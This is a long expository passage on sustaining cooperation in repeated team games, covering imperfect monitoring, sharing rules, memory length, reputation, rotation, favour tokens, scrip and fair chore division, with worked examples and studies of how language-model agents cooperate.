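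*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when a team can escape this. Its central condition is that, for any two agents, the probabilities of the various results must differ depending on which of them deviates. When this holds, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible payoffs above their reservation values, as in the folk theorem for agents that see everything.

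For example, suppose every bad result in the effort game comes from a fault in one agent's part of the job. If everyone works, each agent's part fails in 3.3 percent of rounds. If one agent shirks, its own part fails in 23.3 percent of rounds and the others' rates don't change. The overall chance of a bad result is still 10 percent when everyone works and 30 percent when one agent shirks. But now the agent whose part failed can pay 25 to each of the others. This fine of 50 deters shirking, and when everyone works, each agent receives as much in fines as it pays, on average, so it keeps the full 30.

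The fault doesn't prove who shirked, and an agent that always works still pays in 3.3 percent of rounds. The scheme works as long as A's shirking makes a different pattern of faults more likely than B's or C's would.

The agents don't need cash for this, because the team can move later shares from one agent to another. Ignoring discounting, taking 50 from A over ten rounds lowers A's share from 33.3 to 30.6 percent. The smaller share raises A's gain from shirking by about 1.7 a round. More patient agents can spread the correction over more rounds, which disturbs incentives less. But a run of bad luck can still push an agent's share too low, which helps explain why the loss approaches zero as patience grows but doesn't reach zero at any fixed δ.

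Seeing one agent's effort can help even when results don't show who shirked. Radner and colleagues note that the loss in their partnership arises because both partners' efforts are hidden. If only one partner's effort were hidden, changes in the other's payoff could balance the rewards and punishments. The same idea works in the effort game if everyone can see whether C works. After a bad result, A and B each give up 50 in later payoffs and C receives 100. C can't secretly cause a failure, and its regular share can be reduced to offset what it expects to receive. But C could still profit by bribing A to shirk, as could the outsider who collects a penalty in a single round.

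### Partners who differ

Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, return to two partners and a good-or-bad result, but let the partners differ and choose their shares at the start. They find that if both partners work, the choice of shares affects how patient they have to be to reach the best total payoff, but not the size of that payoff.

The effort game shows why. An agent with share *s* gains 30 − 60*s* by shirking, so a larger share reduces its temptation to shirk but raises someone else's. As long as nobody has more than half, the three temptations add up to 30, and the best total when all three work is 90 − 30/(*L* − 1). This is 75 if *L* is 3 but only 30 if *L* is 1.5.

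When results reveal so little, a team should not try to keep everyone working. Giving A and B half each gains 60 a round without threats, and full teamwork beats this only if *L* is above 2. Kobayashi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two partners who can't both be induced to work in a single round. In the best arrangement, either the more productive partner works alone and takes the whole result, or both work under a more even split.

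The more even split can favour the less productive partner. Suppose success is worth 100 and effort costs each partner 20. The chance of success is 90 percent if both work, 60 percent if only partner 1 works, 50 percent if only partner 2 works and 20 percent if neither does. Kobayashi and colleagues' formula gives partner 1 44 of the 100 from each success and partner 2 the other 56.

Partner 1's work raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so half of 100 would repay its effort. Partner 2's work adds only 30 points, so half would repay only 15 of the 20 it spends on effort. Partner 2 gets more because it is harder to keep working. After effort and occasional punishment, partner 1 averages 19 and partner 2 averages 29.3. Their total of 48.3 is close to the 50 they could have without punishments, and well above the 40 they would get if only partner 1 worked.

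It is hard to call this split fair. The partners' work adds 40 and 30 to the expected result, so the Shapley value would favour partner 1 by 10, but this split favours partner 2 by almost 11. Partner 1 may well have better offers elsewhere, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest compensating such a partner with a fixed payment or status. They also find that partners with equal effort costs lose less to punishments when their abilities are similar, which may be one reason partnerships tend to form among similar people.

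Making the contract more elaborate, by letting the shares depend on past results or by throwing away the proceeds after a failure, doesn't raise the best total. But the threat to throw away the proceeds makes the punishment harsher, so less patient partners can reach the same total. In the example, the smallest δ at which they can reach it falls from 0.37 to 0.26. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with Masahiko Aoki's account of Japanese main banks, whose control over the firms they lent to was most visible when those firms did badly.

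### Teammates who can see each other

An employer may see only a team's joint result even when the members know who worked. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studies long-lasting teams of this kind. Teammates can punish a shirker by shirking later, so the employer can base pay on the joint result and rely on them to discipline each other. They don't punish each other for bad luck, because they respond to the effort they saw rather than the result.

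This makes joint pay much cheaper. Suppose an employer owns the result of the effort game and pays each agent a share of it. In a single round, each agent needs half, so the employer would have to pay an average of 270 on a result of 180. If the agents see one another's effort, follow trigger strategies and have a δ of 0.9, 17.9 percent each is enough. The employer then pays 96 and keeps 84.

*Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, by Arya, Fellingham and Glover, also shows that repeating a task can allow weaker contractual incentives. In one example, an employer could measure each manager separately but does better by tying each one's pay to the performance of both. This gives the managers a reason to watch each other and a way to punish each other.

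Yang (2003), in *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring*, objects that Che and Yoo's argument doesn't cover teams with a known end, and that an employer who sees the results collapse will want to break up the team, which undermines the threat of endless shirking. How much a breakup weakens the threat depends on what the agents can do next. With equal shares in the effort game, the smallest δ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if each agent could move to another job that left it 20 better off per round.

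Yang finds that even a team with a single project can keep its own members working if they see each other's effort along the way and later work adds more than earlier work. Suppose two co-authors have two weeks to write a paper, and each week of work costs an author 14.5. The paper is worth 20 after one author-week of work, 44 after two, 70 after three and 100 after four, and they share its value equally. If neither can see what the other does, and one works both weeks, the other gets 50 − 29 = 21 by doing the same but 44/2 = 22 by doing nothing.

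Now suppose they meet after the first week, and each plans to continue only if both have worked. An author who has done nothing gets half of 20, or 10, so both work in the first week. They also work in the second, because the last week of effort adds 15 to each author's half and costs 14.5. If every week of work added the same amount, the meeting would not help, because each author would be as tempted to stop in the second week as to do nothing in either.

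When nobody can observe individual effort, an employer has to rely on the team's total output. In *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2013) show that if no court can enforce the employer's promises, the best scheme pays everyone a bonus only when total output exceeds a threshold. Larger teams do worse under this scheme unless one member's bad luck tends to coincide with another's good luck, as it may for specialists who serve different kinds of demand. In the effort game with normally distributed luck, a correlation of −0.25 between any two agents' luck would lower the standard deviation of the total from 52 to 37, making the total a more precise measure of effort.

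### What to measure

A team that wants to rely on repetition can use the following checklist:

- Compare how often results are bad when everyone certainly worked and when one agent was absent. The ratio is *L*, which gives the loss from punishing everyone together.
- Record what went wrong and in whose part of the job. If the faults differ according to who shirks, the team can shift later shares instead of stopping work.
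- Let teammates see one another's work where this is cheap. In the effort game with an *L* of 3, full observation saves each agent 5 a round, so it is worth at most 15 a round to the team.
- If nobody can observe effort, check results less often or react only to very bad ones. Both require more patience.
- Count bad results before blaming anyone. In 20 rounds of the effort game, five or more occur 4 percent of the time if everyone works and 76 percent of the time if one agent always shirks.
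- Look for signs of over-punishment. One is that the team keeps stopping although bad results are no more frequent than luck would produce. Another is that shorter stoppages would still deter shirking. A third is that agents spend more on avoiding failure than the failures would cost, as Radner and colleagues' partners do.

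## How much past behaviour to remember

Seeing who shirked is useful only if the agents remember it. Agents without memory can use only unconditional strategies, as *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out, so no future reward can depend on what an agent does now. In the effort game with equal shares, all three agents therefore shirk, however patient they are.

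It is less obvious how much memory a team needs. A longer record gives the agents more information about each other, but also more old failures to respond to.

### One round can be enough

An agent can follow the trigger strategy by remembering only the last round. The agent works if all three agents worked in that round and shirks otherwise. Once one agent shirks, all three shirk in the next round, which leads them to shirk in the round after that, and so on forever. A punishment can therefore last much longer than the agents' memory.

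The trigger strategy holds at a δ of 0.25 if nobody makes mistakes. If each agent instead does the opposite of what it intended in 1 percent of rounds, all three act as intended in 97 percent of rounds (0.99³). Cooperation then lasts about 34 rounds on average before a mistake ends it permanently.

Another plan also uses only the last round. Each agent works if all three acted alike, whether they all worked or all shirked, and shirks otherwise. If A alone shirks, all three shirk in the next round and then go back to work, because they have acted alike again. A gains 10 by shirking and loses 30 a round later, so the plan deters shirking if 30δ ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 1/3. No agent gains by working during the round of shirking either, because it would lose 10 and delay the return to work.

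This plan requires slightly more patience than the trigger strategy, but it recovers from a mistake after a single round of shirking. The table shows each agent's average payoff when everyone errs in 1 percent of rounds, with later rounds weighted by δ as before.

| δ | Trigger strategy | Work if all acted alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| 0.9 | 23.5 | 28.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 28.8 |
| 0.999 | 1.3 | 28.8 |

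Patient agents lose most from the trigger strategy, because they care most about the rounds after the first mistake. Mistakes also make the forgiving plan slightly harder to sustain, raising the smallest δ that sustains it from 0.33 to 0.35.

The forgiving plan is less suitable for large teams. With *n* agents and equal shares, an agent gains 30(*n* − 2)/*n* by shirking, and the punishment still takes away only one payoff of 30. The plan therefore works only if δ is at least (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 0.8 for ten agents and 0.98 for a hundred. Large teams also make mistakes in more rounds. If each agent errs 1 percent of the time, ten agents all act as intended in 90 percent of rounds, and a hundred agents in only 37 percent.

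### Responding to one agent in a group

When only two agents interact, either can respond to the other without affecting anyone else. The best-known plan for doing so is tit for tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. It won a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, as *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts.

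Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, note that it is hard to direct reciprocity at a particular member of a group. If A shirks to punish B, the joint result falls by 60, and B and C lose 20 each, even though C worked. C may then shirk to punish A, who was only responding to B.

Counting how many agents worked doesn't solve this. Suppose each agent works if at least two of the three worked in the last round. The team then ignores a single mistake, but also an agent that never works. B could shirk in every round and collect 40, while A and C get 10 each. If the agents instead require that all three worked, this is the trigger strategy again.

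Pinheiro and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents that formed groups and repeatedly decided whether to contribute to a common pool. An agent could use any rule based on how many had contributed in the last round, which gives 32 rules in a group of three. Agents tended to copy rules that earned more, and new rules occasionally appeared at random. With about 25 rounds per game and an error rate of 5 percent, the most successful rules resembled the forgiving plan, which Pinheiro and colleagues call all-or-none. This held for groups of two to ten. At error rates above 10 percent, the successful rules became more tolerant and no longer required unanimity.

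Among agents that never contributed, however, all-or-none had an advantage only once enough of the population already used it, so it didn't spread from every starting point.

The plan also depends on the whole team following it. Suppose A and B do, but C works in every round out of kindness. After one mistake, A and B shirk while C works. Because the three haven't acted alike, A and B go on shirking. They get 20 each and C gets −10, compared with 30 each before the mistake. If each agent errs in 1 percent of rounds, this lasts about 100 rounds on average and usually ends when C shirks by accident. C would help everyone more by shirking with A and B for one round after the mistake.

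If C instead never works, A and B work in every other round. They average 5 and C averages 20. C would earn more by following the plan, but A and B never learn that C always shirks, because with one round of memory they can't tell repeated shirking from a single mistake.

### When a longer memory helps

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extend all-or-none to longer memories. They require that agents keep cooperating after everyone has cooperated, return to cooperation soon after a mistake, and punish a defection for *k* rounds. They prove that any strategy that does all this is equivalent to cooperating only if, in each of the last *k* rounds, all agents acted alike. Without discounting, it is an equilibrium with credible threats if

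*k* ≥ gain from shirking once / loss in each round of punishment.

In the effort game with equal shares, the right-hand side is 10/30, so remembering one round is enough. Unequal shares can require more rounds. An agent with 20 percent of the result gains 18 by shirking and loses 6 in each round of punishment, so the team has to remember three rounds. With a share of 18 percent, the agent gains 19.2 and loses 2.4 per round, so the team has to remember eight. Equal shares therefore require less memory as well as less patience.

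A longer memory used in this way also makes mistakes more harmful, because each one stops work for *k* rounds. The table assumes equal shares and an error rate of 1 percent, but the smallest δ is the value needed when there are no errors.

| Rounds remembered | Smallest δ | Rounds in which the team tries to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 55% |
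| 80 | 0.25 | 9% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second round of memory. After that, the agents are only holding grudges for longer.

Longer memory is more useful when cooperation brings a smaller benefit relative to its cost. Hilbe and colleagues study the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. All-or-none needs only one round of memory if *b* is at least twice *c*, and only two if *b* is at least 1.5 times *c*. In their simulations, cooperation among agents that could remember two rounds rose sharply once *b*/*c* passed 1.5. Of the 65,536 rules that always prescribe a definite action and use at most two rounds, only 11 were both stable and fully cooperative apart from mistakes. All 11 were forms of all-or-none, some with a delayed punishment.

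Agents can also use a longer memory to respond more gently to each defection. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) analyses rules based on how often the partner defected in the last *n* rounds. To sustain full cooperation in the same game, an agent has to cooperate every time if the partner never defected in those rounds, and lower its probability of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*) for each remembered defection. If *b* is twice *c*, an agent that remembers one round can cooperate at most half the time after a defection. An agent that remembers four rounds can cooperate up to 87.5 percent of the time after one defection, but it has to keep the probability that low for four rounds, so the total punishment is the same.

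In one set of simulations, agents with longer memories cooperated more, but the improvement was much smaller if they counted defections without tracking when they occurred. Hilbe and colleagues found something similar. Knowing the order of past actions helps agents recognise that they are following the same plan, and a record that keeps only totals loses that order.

A longer memory can also protect agents from exploitation. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) constructs a strategy for *n* agents that aims at full cooperation despite errors but never lets the others come out ahead. It uses the last 2*n* − 1 rounds, or five for a team of three. All-or-none doesn't give this protection, since a permanent shirker averages 20 while its all-or-none teammates average 5.

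Agents may also need to remember their own payoffs to judge which plan works best. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* finds systematically more cooperation when agents remember their payoffs perfectly, especially if cooperation is very beneficial. A team can therefore have good reason to keep full payoff records for choosing its rules, even if those rules depend only on the last round or two.

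### When partners change

Remembering one's own teammates is not enough if they keep changing. Suppose 300 agents form new random teams of three in every round. An agent that shirks will probably never meet the same teammates again, and its new teammates won't know what it did. To deter shirking, each agent needs a reputation, meaning information about its past conduct that new teammates can see.

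The record can be very short. Suppose an agent that shirks without a good reason gets a mark. In its next team it has to work while the others rest, and the mark is then removed. The agent gains 10 by shirking but gets −10 instead of 30 in the following round, so a δ of 0.25 is enough to deter shirking and to make a marked agent accept its punishment. Its new teammates get 20 each instead of 30, so the punishment again lowers the payoffs of innocent agents.

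The mark has to distinguish justified shirking from free-riding. The two teammates that rest during the penance also don't work, so if the record lists only who worked, they get marks too. In their next teams, the punishment then spreads to agents that had nothing to do with the original offence.

Without any record of past behaviour, agents can still try to enforce cooperation as a community. Each agent could stop working for good once it meets a shirker, so that one case of shirking eventually spreads to everyone. But among 300 agents, the original shirker would typically earn more than 30 a round for about five rounds, and it would take until the seventh for about nine in ten agents to have stopped working. The threat therefore deters shirking only if δ is at least about 0.76. Accidental shirking would also set off the spread. At an error rate of 1 percent, about three of the 300 agents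 would shirk by accident in the first round, and cooperation would collapse within a few more rounds.

A reputation works only if agents can't escape it. If an agent can get a new identity with a clean record for free, it can shirk and earn 40 in every round, so the mark deters nobody, however accurate it is.

One solution is to treat newcomers as if they had a mark, so that a new identity is no better than a bad reputation. Honest newcomers then have to do a round of penance for something they didn't do, which leaves each of them 40 worse off than normal work would. An entry fee can take less from them. It has to be at least 10/δ, or 11.1 at a δ of 0.9, because a shirker that changes its identity pays the fee one round after it gains 10. The community can return the fee to agents that leave with a good record.

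Bad memory can also make agents rely on how their partners treated others. In the simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit for tat did best as long as agents remembered every partner's last action. Once they sometimes forgot, a rule of indirect reciprocity replaced it, and the population either cooperated about half the time or stopped cooperating altogether.

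Language models sometimes cooperate with strangers whose past behaviour they don't know. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma in two teams of three and hid each new opponent's identity in the first round. Two of the three models they tested cooperated most in these first rounds when they played repeatedly with everyone and their teams also competed. But in that condition Tonini and Galke also instructed the models to maximise their group's score, so the models weren't purely self-interested.

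### How much memory helps people

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that controlled how much people could remember. In groups of eight, 368 students in Beijing played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student played a random, anonymous member of the group in every round, so nobody could keep track of the others. Before each choice, the screen showed what the student and their current partner had done in their most recent meetings with each other. The number of meetings shown ranged from zero to four, depending on the session.

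With no history, cooperation fell from about 50 percent to about 10 percent. With any history, it eventually rose above 50 percent, so the largest gain came from having some memory instead of none. Cooperation was highest, at about 60 percent, when students saw two meetings, which was significantly higher than with zero or four. Ma and colleagues don't report a significant difference between two meetings and one or three, so the experiment doesn't establish that two is the ideal number.

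Pairs of students who saw only mutual cooperation in their past meetings were less likely to defect if they saw more of those meetings. But pairs who saw only mutual defection were more likely to try cooperating again if they saw just one meeting. Past defections influenced students more than past cooperation did.

Ma and colleagues' model predicts that cooperation keeps falling as memory grows beyond two meetings, but they tested only pairs, with memories of no more than four meetings.

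### The memory curse in language models

Language models can see a complete transcript of past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing between 0 and 80 past rounds affects cooperation in seven models and four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. They were instructed to maximise their long-run payoff and told that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another.

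Cooperation fell as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, it stayed at 90 percent or more for all histories of at least two rounds. The game most like the effort game is a public goods game for three agents, in which each receives 1.5 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in this game.

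| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 |

Incentives don't explain the decline, because with these payoffs the trigger strategy would sustain full cooperation at a δ of 0.5, well below the 0.99 chance of another round. Even a fairly short history can reduce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time with two rounds of history, 36 percent with five and 21 percent with 80.

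To test whether the length of the text was lowering cooperation, Liu and colleagues still showed five models 80 rounds of a trust game, but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 7 to 97 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2 to 88 percent for Llama-4-Scout and from 10 to 84 percent for Gemma. It rose less for GPT-OSS-20B, from 3 to 36 percent, and for Mistral, from 35 to 45 percent.

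The content of the history therefore matters more than its length. These three most responsive models also cooperated much more than when they saw only two real rounds, when their rates were 45 to 51 percent. So a long record of good behaviour supports cooperation, as it did among the students Ma and colleagues studied. But a team can't use an invented record as a remedy without deceiving its members, and an agent that believes one is easy to exploit.

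Liu and colleagues also report that asking models to reason before choosing often makes the decline worse. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. But this comparison uses, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. Gemma earned more with reasoning in both the trust game and the public goods game.

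In another test, after Mistral was trained on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation when given 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. But 98 percent of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate. The results don't show whether it would stop cooperating with a persistent shirker.

These are small and medium-sized open models, and stronger ones may handle a long history better. Liu and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and some results varied widely. The 45.8 percent for Llama-4-Scout in the table, for example, has a standard deviation of 24 points. Playing against copies of itself may also exaggerate a model's tendencies, because all the agents respond to a setback in the same way.

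Liu and colleagues varied memory within a team. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B saw two rounds and its two partners saw 80, it contributed 38 percent of the time and they contributed 5 percent. Adding agents with long memories didn't always reduce cooperation, since teams of Llama-4-Scout with mixed memories cooperated more than teams whose members all saw two rounds. But when memories differ, the burden can be unequal even if the shares are equal, because the agents that forget sooner may do most of the work.

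## Taking turns and keeping a running balance

A record of who did what can deter shirking and settle whose turn it is. A team that meets repeatedly can let one agent bear the whole cost of this round and another the whole cost of the next, while a team that meets once has to divide each cost among its members.

### Rotation

Suppose the four agents in the buying example need a new item every round, with the same prices and search costs as before, and take turns as buyer. Splitting every receipt costs them a total of 0.25 a round, or an average of 0.0625 per agent. If each buyer instead pays the whole price itself, it searches properly and the total falls to 0.20. Each agent bears this cost once every four rounds, an average of 0.05 a round.

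A fixed payment to the buyer achieves the same total in a single round, but rotation needs no estimates, receipts or payments between agents.

Rotation can also make purchases possible that no agent would make in a single round. Suppose the item is worth 0.08 to each agent, or 0.32 to the team. No agent would buy it alone for 0.20. Even if the others reimburse three quarters of the receipt, the buyer still bears 0.10 and loses 0.02, so every agent would rather someone else bought it. With rotation, each agent gains 0.03 a round on average.

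An agent is most tempted to quit when its own turn comes, because it then bears 0.20 for an item worth 0.08. If the arrangement ends when anyone refuses a turn, the agent will buy as long as the items it gets before its next turn are worth at least 0.20 to it now:

0.08(1 + δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 0.20.

This holds for δ of about 0.7 or more. An unlucky search doesn't change the calculation, because finishing the job still costs the buyer 0.20 on average, however many stores it has already visited.

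The order of turns matters to impatient agents. When δ is 0.9, the agent that buys first bears the equivalent of 0.058 a round, and the one that buys fourth bears 0.042. The team can draw lots for the order, or reverse it in every second cycle (A, B, C, D, D, C, B, A). Reversing the order narrows the range to between 0.049 and 0.052, but it requires two agents to buy twice in a row, which they will do only if δ is at least about 0.83.

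Rotation also evens out luck, though slowly. An agent's cost per round typically differs from 0.05 by 0.027 after one turn each, and by 0.008 after ten turns each.

### Turns of unequal size

A fixed rotation can divide costs very unfairly when some jobs cost more than others. Suppose A, B and C take turns at jobs that cost 90, 30, 30, 90, 30 and 30, and all three benefit equally from each job. A gets both of the 90-cost jobs and bears 180 in total, while B and C bear 60 each.

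A running balance corrects this. The team records what each agent has borne, subtracts an equal share of the total so far, and gives the next job to the agent with the lowest balance. In this example, ties go to the agent that comes first alphabetically.

| Job's cost | Fixed rotation | Running balance | Balances of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A | A | +60, −30, −30 |
| 30 | B | B | +50, −10, −40 |
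| 30 | C | C | +40, −20, −20 |
| 90 | A | B | +10, +40, −50 |
| 30 | B | C | 0, +30, −30 |
| 30 | C | C | −10, +20, −10 |

The agents now bear 90, 120 and 90. The team can apply this rule without knowing what jobs are coming. Two agents' totals never differ by more than the cost of the largest single job, because whoever takes a job had the lowest total before taking it.

If the team credits a buyer's account with the price on the receipt, it is splitting receipts again, with a delay. A buyer in the four-agent team that pays 0.40 instead of 0.20 gets 0.20 more credit, and the other three eventually bear three quarters of the difference. A patient buyer therefore stops searching at 0.4 again. It searches properly only if the team credits a fixed amount for each kind of job, such as 0.20 for this one, whatever the buyer spent.

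The account also needs a limit on debt. Suppose an agent in the buying team owes *D*, and the agents would share all costs equally once it had repaid. The agent would then gain 0.03 a round, so it does better by repaying than by leaving only if

*D* ≤ 0.03 / (1 − δ).

The limit is 0.30 when δ is 0.9 but only 0.06 when δ is 0.5. An impatient team can therefore tolerate only small debts and may have to split large jobs into smaller ones.

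*Soft transactions* (Lau, 2015) models friendships in much the same way. Each player's choices depend on the past only through a single number, the "soft debt" between the two, so their strategies don't need to respond to particular recent actions. In some equilibria, they keep returning favours as long as this debt stays below a limit. A person who needs help can also compare the cost of a friend's help with the market price.

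### Favours that nobody can demand

In a rotation, everyone can see when an agent refuses its turn, but often only that agent knows whether it could have helped. A colleague who says they have no time this week may be telling the truth, so the team can't punish every refusal.

Markus Möbius studied this problem in 2001 with two players who get random chances to help each other. Only the player who gets a chance knows about it. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) describes the solution as a "chips mechanism". Each player starts with the same number of chips and gives one to the other for each favour. A player with no chips left gets no help until it earns one. Players help because they want the chip, so nobody has to check whether a player who didn't help was really busy.

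For example, suppose a favour costs the helper 10 and is worth 30 to the other agent. Each round, there is a 25 percent chance that only A can help, a 25 percent chance that only B can, and a 50 percent chance that neither can. If there are *K* tokens in total, every division of them between A and B is equally common in the long run. When one agent could help, the other has no token 1/(*K* + 1) of the time, and the favour is then lost. The agents carry out two thirds of the possible favours with one token each, and eight ninths with four each.

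More tokens therefore help only as long as agents still want to earn another. An agent that already holds several will not spend the next one for a long time, so it values that token less. When δ is 0.9 and there are two tokens per agent, an agent with three tokens values a fourth at only 6.8, less than the 10 it gives up by helping, so it will pretend to be busy. With one token per agent, an agent with one token values a second at 10.9, just enough to make helping worthwhile.

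| δ | Most tokens each agent can start with | Favours carried out | Average gain per agent and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 89% | 4.4 |
| 0.999 | 13 | 96% | 4.8 |

The most the agents could gain is 5. *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate* (Kawahara, 2019) shows that the number of tokens should grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), and that the loss then shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). As agents become more patient, no equilibrium based on what both players can see makes the loss shrink faster than that, although some schemes can still do better than simple tokens at a given δ.

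Tokens work less well when favours vary in cost. According to Olszewski and Safronov's *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (2018), simple token strategies come close to full efficiency in a class of symmetric games if each player has two possible private situations, such as being able to help or not. With more than two, such as a low, medium or high cost of helping, they may not, because a fixed price of one token per favour can't reflect those differences. The companion paper, *Efficient chip strategies in repeated games*, allows richer strategies, which come close to efficiency in many more two-player games and, under stronger conditions, in games with any number of players.

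### Forgiving old debts

When one agent runs out of tokens, the other stops helping it, even though a favour would still give the recipient three times what the helper gives up. Forgiving the debt restarts the exchange but makes tokens less valuable to the agent that earned them.

Suppose that δ is 0.95 and each of two agents starts with one token. If one agent holds both tokens and nobody helps in a round, a lottery returns one to the other agent with a probability of 10 percent. An agent with one token then values a second at 10.4, which is enough for it to keep helping, and the agents carry out 70 percent of possible favours, compared with 67 percent without the lottery. If the probability is 20 percent, the second token is worth only 8.4, which is too little to make helping worthwhile. Forgiveness therefore raises efficiency only if it leaves agents enough reason to help.

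Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, report considerably higher payoffs when the terms of exchange can vary than with one-for-one tokens. In their best equilibria, a favour is worth less in exchange as a player's credit grows, and a debtor's position improves during periods when nobody helps.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also find that letting debts shrink works better than a simple exchange in which each player waits for its last favour to be returned. In their model, a player that is owed a favour should still do smaller favours when it can. If it hides a chance to help, the round looks like one with no chance to help, and the other player's debt to it shrinks. A debtor also loses by waiting, because it becomes the favoured player as soon as it returns the favour.

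They find that the players may not need an account when quiet rounds are rare. Severely punishing both players after a quiet round then deters them from hiding their chances, and the players are seldom punished.

### Money as a record

Tokens can also work between strangers, because an agent can earn one by helping A and spend it on help from B, whom the agent has never met. Kocherlakota (1996) generalizes this in *Money is memory*, which compares economies with money to economies with memory. Money is an object in fixed supply that nobody wants for its own sake. With memory, each agent knows the full history of everyone it has dealt with, directly or indirectly. The paper proves that agents can sustain with memory any outcome they can sustain with money.

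To see why, suppose that the agents keep a shared record instead of passing coins. They can record an imaginary balance for each agent, add to it when that agent helps and subtract from it when that agent receives help, and then treat each other exactly as they would if the balances were coins. But coins can't always replace a record. A full record could show whether an agent has no coins because it refused many requests or because nobody asked it for help, while the lack of coins alone doesn't show which. Kocherlakota therefore calls money a primitive form of memory.

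For many teams, a simple running balance is enough. *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019) describes the Capitol Hill Babysitting Co-op, whose couples paid each other for babysitting in scrip, an artificial currency. It also describes a proposal to award points to hospitals when they submit patient-donor pairs to a central kidney exchange and deduct points when they carry out transplants.

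Whoever runs such a system has to decide how much scrip to issue. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), agents accept a request for work only while they hold less than a certain amount, just as an agent with three tokens may not want a fourth. If there is too little scrip, many agents can't pay for help. If there is too much, nobody wants to earn more and all work stops. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) call this a monetary crash in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, and find that the best amount per agent is just below the point where it occurs, so a cautious organiser should aim somewhat lower.

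### Repeated division of chores

Running balances and tokens both require a price for each job, but rotation can work without prices even when the agents disagree about which jobs are worse.

A division of chores is envy-free if no agent would prefer another's chores to its own. When two agents have to divide one unpleasant chore, no division is envy-free, because whoever gets it would rather be the other. If the chore comes up twice, each can do it once. Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items*, show that taking turns prevents envy for any set of recurring chores and any number of agents *n*, provided the number of rounds is a multiple of *n*. The team divides the chores into *n* bundles in any way and passes each bundle to the next agent after every round. All the agents end up having done the same work, so none envies another, however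 they feel about the chores.

With any other number of rounds, the team can't even guarantee that each agent bears at most an equal share. If three agents face a chore that costs 100 in each of four rounds, one of them must do it at least twice and so bears at least 200, more than the equal share of about 133.

Rotation can also waste skill. Suppose a team of three agents must do one small chore and one big chore in each of three rounds. The small chore costs every agent 1, while the big one costs 3 for agents 1 and 2 but only 1 for agent 3. Igarashi and colleagues show that in a case like this, an envy-free plan must give every agent each chore once. If agent 1 then traded its big chore for agent 3's small one, agent 1 would save 2 and agent 3 would lose nothing, but agent 2 would envy agent 1. With more than two agents, a team may therefore have to choose between avoiding envy and avoiding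 waste. If it requires only that no agent bears more than an equal share of the total cost, as that agent measures it, it can always find a plan without waste when the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of agents.

### Fairness along the way

A plan that is fair at the end can be very unfair before then. Suppose six housemates do six daily chores, one each, and everyone moves to the next harder chore each day. After three days, one housemate has done only the three easiest chores and another only the three hardest.

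In *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) look for better orders using only the ranking of the chores, so the housemates needn't agree on how much worse one chore is than another. Their strictest condition requires, for example, that after three days everyone has had at least one chore from the easiest third and at least two from the easiest two thirds. They find such schedules for teams of up to 11, but prove that none exists for 12 or for any team larger than 108. A weaker condition, which considers only each housemate's easiest chore so far, can be met for every team size.

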